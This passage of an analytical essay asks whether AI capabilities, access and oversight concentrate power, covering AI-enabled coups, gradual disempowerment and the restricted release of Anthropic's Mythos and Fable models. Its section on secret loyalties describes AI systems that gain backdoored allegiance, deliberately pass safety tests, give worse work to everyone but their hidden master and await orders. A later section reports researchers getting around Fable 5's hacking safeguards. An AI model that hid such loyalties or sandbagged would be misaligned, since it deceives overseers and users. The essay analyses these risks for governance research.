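The same dependence may help explain why democracy became common. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy less when they fear revolt more and redistribution less. Industrialisation made revolt more threatening, because it brought crowds into cities and conscripts into mass armies, and it made redistribution less threatening, because a car factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate. If this is right, full automation could undo much of the change. Strikes would lose their force, machines could suppress protests, and a population living on state payments would have more reason to vote for large transfers of wealth, which would make elites more afraid of democracy. However, the theory leaves many historical cases unexplained, and two centuries of widespread democracy are not much evidence about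 what sustains it.

### Loyal AI workforces

Davidson and his co-authors apply the argument to coups. They worry about AI workforces loyal to one person or a small group. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always had to recruit supporters and keep them, but AI could replace even the closest allies once the coup succeeded.

Nobody has to be planning a coup when an institution adopts such a workforce. In one of their scenarios, a country faces a dangerous rival and buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't clearly say what to do when the two conflict, and the robots then obey some illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and insists that they prioritize presidential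 directives. The press protests and officials resign, but the president no longer needs the officials.

A capable AI workforce makes loyalty to one person possible on a scale that no human army has offered. A ruler has to earn or compel the loyalty of each officer and may lose it later, whereas a single decision about training could make every copy of an AI system loyal. That loyalty isn't inherent to the technology, because someone has to decide whom the systems obey, and developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders.

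An AI system's loyalty may also be secret. Davidson and his co-authors describe a chief executive who has replaced his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the company sells these loyal systems to the army. They can put a lot of effort into passing their safety tests, so they pass, and then they wait for his order.

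When they wrote the report in April 2025, the authors thought it would be very difficult for anyone to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, partly because it took so much technical work. But researchers had already built demonstration models that hid their aims until they could act on them, and the authors expected the automation of AI research to remove the need for human accomplices. Detection will improve too, but the authors feared that auditors would still fall behind if they had weaker AI than the company they were auditing or couldn't see its training data.

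Secret loyalties complicate any remedy that relies on wide access. A secretly loyal system could give its full ability to whoever it secretly serves, and slightly worse work or misleading advice to everyone else. But this danger depends on who built the model. Several independent developers would be unlikely to hide the same loyalty in all their systems, so a government that bought from all of them would be safer. Secret loyalties are compatible with the view that access determines whether AI concentrates power, because everyone else using such a system would have access to its full capability only on paper.

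### Losing power without a dictator

The argument doesn't depend on anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems couldn't run without human work. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can buy coffee because other people grow, ship and brew it, and most customers can pay for it because they do useful work themselves.

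If AI does work more cheaply than people, workers receive a smaller share of income, and what people want has less influence on what firms produce. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policies that might have slowed the change. In this account, no one has to intend the result, and the economy may look healthy while it happens.

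Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Davidson and his co-authors about who might gain power. They think much of it could pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans generally. That would be a disaster for people, but it might not be power concentration as defined earlier. Suppose power moved from a few governments to thousands of AI systems with conflicting aims. If AI systems count as actors, both the strongest actor's share and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would fall, so the change could register as an improvement. A measure that counts only humans would miss most of the change.

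Their scenario also depends on several trends continuing together for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If people reacted to the early losses by slowing or redirecting AI, the later ones might not follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and other interests to obstruct this reaction, but that is a prediction about politics that doesn't follow from AI's ability to do the work.

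Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, emphasize incentives. They think powerful actors take care of ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the actors' hold on power. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offer free meals because they need engineers. They expect the returns from investing in people to disappear with AI that replaces labour.

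Drago and Laine draw an analogy with states that depend on oil revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. If governments began to rely on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Oil states vary widely, however. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept the oil wealth. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats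 rulers think they face.

The comparison shows that resource income doesn't determine how well people live. It is less useful as evidence about power, because both countries had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Omanis whose children survived had gained something very important, but not necessarily any say in government. Norway is a better counterexample, because it gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Existing institutions can evidently survive a source of income that doesn't depend on most citizens' work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to police its streets and run its ministries, and a state with AI might not need its citizens even for that.

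### Can wide access give people their leverage back?

The fifth step of the argument is right that access to AI doesn't make a ruler need people again, but owning AI could give people back some of the leverage they lost as workers. If millions of citizens owned AI systems that together produced a good share of the country's wealth, the government would have to tax them, and they could withhold the taxes or move their systems elsewhere.

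Drago and Laine propose something close to this. They deny that the curse is inevitable, and want developers first to build AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, and later to align AI with individual users and give everyone some control in the AI economy. The first step concerns what AI does, and the second concerns who controls it. They therefore accept that AI that replaces labour is dangerous by default, but they don't accept that it concentrates power whoever holds it.

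Their plan faces the same problem that Winner described with plutonium. *The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that spreading powerful technology helps people who want to cause havoc, and that the threat of havoc gives others a reason to centralise control. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen the world's defences against AI catastrophes as well as spread the technology. If the defences come too late, wide access could lead to the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

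Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that economic growth and the ability of democratic governments to respond may soften AI's effects on democracy. These more ordinary remedies could help while voters still control their governments, but they would do little after a leader with a loyal AI army had stopped holding elections.

Winner's distinction between the inside of a system and the society around it also limits the argument. Suppose the owner of a ten-person design firm replaces all her staff with AI. She has more power within the firm, because nobody there can refuse her instructions. But if thousands of people can now start such firms alone, the largest design companies may lose business, and power in the industry may become less concentrated.

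Armies are different because a country normally has only one. If its commander no longer needs soldiers, small rival armies don't form and reduce his share of military power, and most people would strongly oppose it if they did. The claim that AI concentrates power whoever holds it is therefore much more convincing for work that serves a single chain of command than for work in general. But the claim is then narrower, because it depends on AI doing that work for that institution.

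### Does AI favour central control?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could turn centralized information, once the main handicap of authoritarian governments, into their advantage. In his account, democracies outperformed dictatorships in the twentieth century partly because they spread information and decisions among many people. The Soviet Union tried to centralize both, and nobody at the center could process the information fast enough to decide well. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it often works better with more data.

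The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may leave autocrats worse informed. People under a dictatorship hide what they think, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A model that learns from such data will reproduce the distortions. The ruler may then trust the results because they seem to come from an impartial machine, and act on them in ways that make the next round of data worse. Democracies have problems with AI too, but elections and a free press give them some chance of discovering their mistakes.

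Harari is mainly concerned with how much information a government can process, while Farrell and his co-authors are concerned with whether the information is true. Processing more information doesn't help if frightened officials report false harvest figures. Some AI could get around this by using satellite images of the fields, which don't depend on what officials are willing to report. It is much harder to find out what citizens think of a government they are afraid to criticize, and better surveillance may make them more careful.

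Even if Farrell and his co-authors are right, bad information makes a ruler govern badly but doesn't necessarily make him less powerful. A dictator can misjudge a harvest, let a province starve and remain in office. Such mistakes used to endanger rulers partly because hungry workers could strike and unpaid soldiers could mutiny. If AI has replaced those workers and soldiers, a ruler could make worse mistakes and still be more likely to stay in power.

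## The view that the effect belongs to a capability in a setting

Access explains a lot about flaw discovery, but much less about a police force of obedient machines. On the third view, a capability has a tendency to concentrate power or to spread it, but the tendency shows only in some settings, just as a glass is always fragile but breaks only when something hits it. If so, nobody can work out the effect from the capability alone, or from a list of the people who have access to it.

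### What it means to have a tendency

Philosophers call tendencies such as fragility *dispositions*, and have found them hard to define. The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. But a glass in good packing material wouldn't break when struck, and most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call the packing a *masker* because it prevents the breakage without changing the glass.

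Oversight can mask a capability in the same way. Suppose a security service needs a court's permission for every break-in, and the court usually refuses. A new system for finding security flaws then adds little to the service's power, and after ten years of this people may conclude that the system is harmless. If a new government abolishes the court, the service gains the power at once, although nobody has changed the system.

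People can also see a tendency where there is none. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, someone hates the sound of styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a chess program would concentrate power if a king promised his army to whoever owned the best one, but nobody would attribute that effect to the program's ability to play chess.

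Lewis dealt with such cases by counting only breakages that happen through a direct and standard process. A developer has to count some indirect effects too. In the plutonium economy that Winner described, power would become concentrated only indirectly, through the state's efforts to prevent theft. Those efforts are predictable, so anyone deciding whether to build the industry should count them.

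The philosophers Manley and Wasserman proposed a definition that suits AI better. On their account, a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. A few cases in which packing material protects the glass don't matter much. A wine glass is more fragile than a mug because it would break in more cases. We could likewise say that flaw discovery tends to concentrate power more than translation does, without claiming that it always does.

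The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to decide what counts as a proportion when there are infinitely many cases and some matter more than others. Someone who gives police states and democracies equal weight will find a different tendency in an AI capability than someone who weights each setting by how likely it is. Weighting by likelihood is the natural choice for someone deciding what to build.

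Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition can depend on anything outside the object that has it. Park (2017) argues in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* that it can't, appealing to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world with nothing else in it. A model's ability to find software flaws might pass this test, but a tendency to concentrate power can't, because a model alone in the universe would have no software to attack and nobody to dominate. So if the tendency exists at all, it belongs partly to the people and institutions around the model.

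### Capabilities and affordances

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes a system's *absolute capabilities*, what it could do in some possible circumstances, from its *contextual capabilities*, what it can do now. The difference depends on the system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but nobody can chat with it until someone loads and runs it.

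They add *reachable capabilities*, which include what a system could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so could find a calculator.

Affordances include the tools a system can use, the guardrails that limit it and the number of people it reaches, so they overlap with access and deployment but exclude much of oversight. For example, a court that punishes an official for an illegal search doesn't change the system's affordances, though it may discourage the next official from using the system.

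A system can also be capable of something without being inclined to do it. Sharkey and colleagues call a system's inclinations its *propensities*. GPT-3.5, for example, usually refused to produce harmful content, but users who got around its safeguards showed that it could.

Because of these distinctions, Sharkey and colleagues want a new audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts the distinction between capabilities and affordances, and describes affordances as part of what determines how close a system gets to the limit of its capabilities. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI providers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities when they look for systemic risks.

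Tests of a capability on its own also have limited meaning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also notes that the same test of how well a system classifies things matters more in criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

However, the framework of Sharkey and colleagues fits accidents and misuse better than power concentration. In their account, more affordances mean more contextual capabilities, which mean more potential for harm. That seems right for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon. But giving every software maintainer a system that finds security flaws also increases the system's affordances, and may weaken the security service that used to have it alone. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that developers not release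 model weights openly unless they can show that it is safe. A regulator who followed this advice while thinking only about misuse could concentrate power further.

### Knives and bayonets

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) describes a tendency another way in *On Good and Evil*, where he replies to people who call AI neutral because it can serve good or evil. He compares technologies to a ball, which may be at rest because no forces act on it or because two equal forces push it from opposite sides. In the second case, it will roll as soon as one force becomes stronger. Floridi thinks technologies, which he calls *double-charged*, are never at rest in the first way, because people always design them with some values and uses in mind.

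A tool's potential for good and its potential for harm need not be equal. People can use a knife to kill or to spread butter, but a child's blunt butter knife is nearly useless for killing, and a bayonet is awkward for spreading butter. This view improves on the observation that any tool has good and bad uses, because it allows for some tools lending themselves to harm much more readily than others.

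Floridi also thinks designers are responsible for the balance, since they can change it. One of his examples is a gun that fires only for verified users. AI developers have similar choices. A service that finds software flaws could report them only to the software's maintainers, which would make it less useful to a spy and nearly as useful for defence. But such a design builds an access restriction into the product, so the line between a capability and its setting depends partly on what the developer chooses to include.

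Floridi's charges describe whether a technology leans towards good or evil, which doesn't always match how widely it spreads power. A cheap rifle is charged towards harm, but if Orwell was right, it also helps ordinary people resist a despot. Floridi claims that digital technologies are much more strongly charged towards good, provided people design them properly, but he gives little evidence apart from a comparison with a Swiss Army knife.

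Floridi is more cautious in judging facial recognition. The EU's AI Act treats it as likely to bring more risks than advantages, but he thinks one could reasonably find it less problematic, depending on the context, and that other countries may regulate it differently. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with his metaphor of forces acting on a ball. Those forces can be added up because each has a definite size. If the size of the harmful force depends on which country the technology is in, there is no single balance to calculate.

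### Why nobody can divide the credit

If both the capability and the setting matter, there is usually no answer to how much each contributes. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), which he wrote about genes and environments during a debate over the heritability of IQ. He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

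An invented example shows the same problem with power. Suppose flaw-finding raises a security service's share of power by 20 percentage points when nobody oversees the service, but by only 5 when a court does. Without the capability, there would be no rise, so the capability seems to account for 100% of the 20 points. With a court, the rise would be 15 points smaller, so the lack of a court seems to account for 75%. These shares add up to 175% because 15 of the 20 points need both causes and are counted twice.

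*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* illustrates the temptation to treat capabilities and their setting as separate quantities. It defines a gap between AI and human control as the consequential capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control them. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and treats the subtraction as shorthand. Taken literally, the formula would subtract one kind of thing from another.

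Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking what share of the *differences* between individuals goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin objected that the answer describes only the population studied. Suppose a researcher studies 100 countries whose security services all lack oversight, and half of the countries have flaw-finding systems. Power has become 20 points more concentrated in the countries with the systems and no more concentrated in the others, so the capability explains all the difference. A second researcher studies 100 countries that all have flaw-finding systems, and in half of them courts oversee their use. Concentration has risen 20 points in the countries without this oversight and 5 points in those with it, so oversight explains all the difference. Each result is correct for the countries studied, but neither shows how important capabilities are in general.

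Such figures also don't show what people can change. Lewontin pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still respond completely to a simple change in the environment. Doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism, for example. Similarly, even if differences in AI capabilities explained every difference in power between today's countries, a new court might still reverse the effect. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, writes that Lewontin's observations were correct and that many researchers still under-appreciated them three decades later.

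Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction*, which matches each combination of genes and environment with its result. In one experiment he cites, Dobzhansky and Spassky measured how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few kinds did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their ranking often changed from one temperature to another, so nobody could say which of two kinds was hardier without knowing the temperature.

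We could separate the effect of the chromosome from the effect of the heat only if the difference between two kinds of fly were the same at every temperature. Lewontin thought people assumed this mainly because it was convenient. For AI, it would mean that a capability raised the strongest actor's share of power by the same amount no matter who held it or who was watching, which hardly anyone believes about flaw-finding.

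### A worked example

A similar table for AI would list capabilities instead of chromosomes and settings instead of temperatures. The numbers below are all invented. They show the percentage-point change in the strongest actor's share of power, compared with the same setting without the capability.

| Capability | One unchecked holder | One overseen holder | Wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw-finding | +20 | +5 | −5 |
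| Loyal automated enforcement | +30 | +10 | +5 |

In the first two settings, only the strongest actor has the capability, and the numbers fall when courts, journalists or legislators can see and stop what that actor does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that concentrated power is most problematic when the people it affects can't understand a decision, negotiate the terms, switch to another provider or get anyone to review what happened. The argument concerns human rights and doesn't measure anyone's share of power, but it supports treating an actor under oversight as a separate case.

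The −5 for flaw-finding assumes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues think this could eventually happen if defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them (*Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). If patches arrive slowly, the number could be closer to zero, or positive if the strongest actor is also the best attacker.

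Loyal automated enforcement means AI that does the work of police officers and inspectors and obeys whoever commands it. Under wide access, a shopkeeper could have an AI guard as good as the government's, but he still couldn't arrest the president. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, while a government can restrain its people by limiting what they may say. It raises the concern that people in power are better placed than others to use AI to impose such restraints. That makes a positive number plausible, but doesn't settle whether it should be 5 or 1.

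In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the word "loyal" adds a propensity (obeying one person) to a capability (enforcing rules). A system that was equally good at police work but refused unlawful orders would need its own row, probably with smaller numbers.

The earlier calculation weighted the effects of exclusive and wide access by their probabilities. With any number of settings, it becomes:

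Expected effect of *k* = Σ P(*s* | *k*) × Δ(*k*, *s*)

Here Δ(*k*, *s*) is the number in the table, Σ means the sum over all settings, and P(*s* | *k*) is the probability of setting *s* given that capability *k* exists.

Suppose the probabilities of an unchecked holder, an overseen holder and wide access are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average for flaw-finding is then

0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = +6.5

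and for enforcement it is +14.5. Now suppose that access spreads more easily and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Flaw-finding averages −0.5, so it slightly disperses power, while enforcement still averages +8.5.

A small change in the probabilities can reverse the result for flaw-finding. If the chance of an overseen holder stays at 20%, flaw-finding concentrates power on average whenever the chance of an unchecked holder is above 12%. The second calculation put that chance at 10%, and nobody can forecast politics accurately enough to tell 10% from 12%. Enforcement concentrates power on average whatever the probabilities are, because its lowest number is +5.

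An average can also obscure a small chance of a very bad outcome. In the second calculation, flaw-finding has a one-in-ten chance of raising the strongest actor's share by 20 points. If that is enough to let a government end free elections, a later period of wide access might not bring them back. For anyone worried about permanent dictatorship, the worst plausible setting therefore matters as well as the average.

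The formula uses the probability of a setting *given* the capability because the two may not be independent. Lewontin mentions that animals sensitive to heat may seek out cooler places, so their genes affect which environment they live in. People may also sort one another by their genes. If employers discriminate by skin colour, economic success could appear heritable in a statistical analysis. A capability might similarly affect who holds it, for example if only a state could afford to run it. Each row of the table would then need its own probabilities.

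### Three verdicts

Nobody has exact numbers for such a table, but a developer could estimate a range for each cell. There are then three possible verdicts:

1. The sign is the same in every plausible setting. Either every range is entirely above zero, so the capability concentrates power, or every range is entirely below zero, so the capability disperses it.
2. The sign depends on the setting. At least one range is entirely above zero and at least one is entirely below it.
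3. The effect is too uncertain to label. This covers everything else, since at least one range then includes zero and the other settings don't clearly disagree.

If the numbers in the table were accurate to within two points, enforcement would get the first verdict and flaw-finding would get the second. Automated persuasion might be an example of the third. Its invented ranges are +5 to +25 for an unchecked holder, −2 to +10 for an overseen one and −10 to +10 under wide access. It could resemble enforcement or flaw-finding, or have little effect once many people have it.

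The first verdict is hard to reach. If a more realistic range for enforcement under wide access were −2 to +12, enforcement would move to the third verdict, even though it might still be the more dangerous of the two capabilities. The word "plausible" matters because someone with enough imagination could find a setting that reverses almost any effect. A developer might leave out settings with less than a 5% chance, but should keep an unlikely one if its effect would be very large. The verdicts give only the direction of an effect, so a developer choosing between projects still needs to know the size of each one.

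This view can accommodate both of the others. The access view would be right if every capability got the second verdict and its effect changed sign only when access changed, while critics of particular capabilities would be right about any that got the first verdict and kept concentrating power under wide access. The third view also claims that oversight can change a capability's effect even when access stays the same. In the table, an unchecked holder and an overseen holder have equally exclusive access to flaw-finding, yet the effect is four times as large without oversight. If real oversight makes no such difference, a rule about access would be enough for flaw-finding, and the third view would have little to add.

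### Do the labels expire?

A critic could object that these labels are only political forecasts. Flaw-finding went from +6.5 to −0.5 because the probabilities changed, while the technology stayed the same. A developer who labelled it power-concentrating in January and built a research programme around that label might have to withdraw the label in June.

The objection works against labels based on averages, but not against the individual cells. Lewontin would have agreed about the averages, since he thought averages of this kind described only one population at one time. The +20 describes what happens *if* one unchecked service has flaw-finding, so it is just as true when the chance of that is 10% as when it is 30%. Similarly, a fragile parcel breaks easily if dropped, however unlikely the courier is to drop it. The first verdict doesn't depend on the probabilities either, once people agree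 on which settings are plausible. The second verdict is a warning that politics will decide the direction, which is useful to know before choosing a policy.

Developers often have some control over the setting, so they should be especially careful about averaging a capability's effects across settings. A company that can give the capability to find software flaws either to one government or to thousands of software maintainers should compare the two results and choose between them rather than average them.

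The numbers in the cells can go out of date as well. If software companies learned to install patches within minutes, a security service would gain less from finding flaws first. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release, and Sharkey and colleagues propose audits that would detect changes in affordances. These measures could both miss a government closing a court, so someone also has to monitor institutions.

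A harder problem is that each setting covers many different cases. "One unchecked holder" could mean a provincial police chief or a nuclear power, so the +20 is an average and, like any average, can stop being accurate. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter finds a similar problem in the definition of fragility that relies on proportions, and argues that the cases it counts must be maximally specific. For AI, the table would have to describe every judge, budget and telephone that might affect the outcome, and nobody could fill it in.

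A developer needs less detail than that. Splitting a setting makes sense when there is evidence that a capability concentrates power in one part of it and disperses power in another. For example, wide access to flaw-finding might disperse power where people update their phones promptly, but concentrate it where most phones no longer receive updates and the security service can exploit old flaws for years. In that case, wide access should be split into two columns.

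## Does a capability determine who gets access to it?

Defenders of the access view say that people who claim a capability concentrates power are only guessing about who will have it. But if some capabilities nearly always end up with a few people, the guess is a good one, and a developer can make it before building anything.

A capability would *determine* who gets access if that access were almost certain to be exclusive, or almost certain not to be, whatever developers and governments decided. It would only *influence* access if exclusive access were more likely for one capability than another at the same company and under the same laws, for example more likely for flaw discovery than for translation. There is decent evidence that capabilities influence access, but very little that they determine it.

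A capability could limit who gets access to it because few people can afford to build it, because it is so dangerous that someone restricts it, or because it automates so much work that fewer people need to use it.

### Cost

Only a few organisations can afford the computing power to train the best AI models, but the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a system to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

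They describe the fall with two functions. The first, *f*ₕ, is how many computing operations an investment of *i* dollars buys. The second, *f*ₐ, is how much performance *p* those operations produce:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips get cheaper over time, and researchers learn to train models with fewer operations. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the *access effect*). The same budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before (the *performance effect*).

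By their figures, the operations that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and the operations needed for the image test halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $280 million a year later, $79 million after two years and $22 million after three. A university with $20 million could train it after a little more than three years, but by then $1 billion would buy the equivalent of about 50 times as much computation as it did at the start. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the nine-month figure comes from image recognition and other kinds of AI may improve at different rates.

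Pilz and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider, because the biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than everyone else and may keep their best algorithms to themselves. The gap narrows when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more spending now barely improves them and smaller developers can catch up. It isn't clear that flaw discovery has such a ceiling. Any one program contains a finite number of flaws, but programmers keep writing new code, and a flaw that only the best model can find is especially valuable to a spy.

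Cost explains why a few companies get new capabilities first, but this isn't specific to flaw discovery. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. A company that can afford such a model gets both flaw discovery and translation, so cost raises *q* for everything the newest models can do. Cost would affect *q* differently for different skills only if one needed its own expensive equipment, as an army of robots would.

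Building a model also costs far more than using it. OpenAI spent about $1,280 on each working attack in its Linux run, which many small companies could afford if a developer sold them the service. Developers can publish a model's weights too, and then nobody else has to pay for the training. The high cost of building a model therefore lets a few developers decide who else gets access, and they can choose to share it or withhold it.

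### Danger

A developer may sell a capability only to some buyers because others would do serious harm with it, or a government may impose that limit. In Winner's plutonium example, danger led to central control through the measures needed to prevent theft. With AI, danger can lead to central control more directly, because a developer can keep the model on its own computers.

Two skills of the same model cost the same to build, but one can be much more dangerous than the other. A company has good reason to worry about strangers using its model to hack hospitals, but little reason to worry about them translating documents. If developers respond to this difference, *q* will be higher for hacking than for translation.

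How dangerous a capability is doesn't determine how many people should have access to it. A developer who thinks a capability is too dangerous for the public could give it to one government, to a thousand software maintainers or to nobody. One cautious developer also can't keep a capability scarce for long if a rival releases it. Restricting access also depends on someone noticing the danger before release, because published weights can't be recalled.

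### Automation

Davidson et al.'s Forethought report on AI-enabled coups describes how access could narrow both between AI projects and within them. The number of leading projects could shrink if development costs keep rising, or if a government merges its country's projects into one. The leading project could also pull further ahead once AI does AI research better than people do, because the project with the best AI researchers would improve fastest and then have even better ones.

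Many employees of an AI project currently need access to its best model because they build and test it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the company released a public model called Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. If AI could do that work, a project would have less reason to give so many people access, and it would have a reason to restrict access because each of them could leak or steal something. Davidson and his co-authors expect that chief executives or government officials could then demand exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity, and either reason might be sincere.

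The number of people with access would also understate how unequal access had become. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. An executive who can run a billion copies can do far more than a customer who can run three, even though both have access to the same model.

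The narrowing of access that Davidson and his co-authors describe comes mainly from one capability, the ability to do AI research, which affects who gets all the others. Automating other kinds of work can reduce the number of people an organization needs and also increase the number who can do the work. A security service that used to employ hundreds of skilled hackers may now need only a few people with a login, so it has to trust fewer people with its secrets. But automation also lets people outside the service who lack the skill do the work, like the reporter who found a flaw in a WordPress plugin.

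This part of their argument is a forecast, and companies that sell AI will still want customers. The other two ways access can narrow have already occurred in a real case.

### How access to Anthropic's Mythos models changed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic didn't plan to offer the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

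Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way probably prevents the most harm per organisation, but it also gives the earliest access to organisations that are already large. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many as had them.

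A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When they detect a request about hacking, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the block on hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted use of its models with hacking skills only to vetted researchers, companies and government partners.

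The two versions are the best evidence that a capability influences access. They had the same developer, training cost and release date. Anyone could pay to use the model's skill at programming or reading charts, but only about 200 organisations could use its skill at hacking. The difference came from the skill, or at least from what Anthropic believed about it. But danger wasn't the only consideration. The classifiers also screened for attempts to train competing models on Fable 5's answers, which a company has commercial reasons to prevent, as well as the security reasons Anthropic gave.

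Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

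The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including some of Anthropic's older and smaller ones. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models. If Anthropic is right, the government cut off access to Fable 5 because of something people could already do with models it did not restrict.

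Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The shutdown wasn't complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners kept Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger, for most purposes. So for two weeks, some organisations could use a very capable flaw-finding model while others could not use a similar one, and the models' difference in capability doesn't explain why.

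The order also stopped the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, from joining Glasswing. Anthropic had offered it a place after months of negotiation, during which European officials travelled to San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. After the order, the EU had to negotiate with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The European Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA's invitation had not yet led to actual access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), contrary to some accounts that the agency lost access it was already using.

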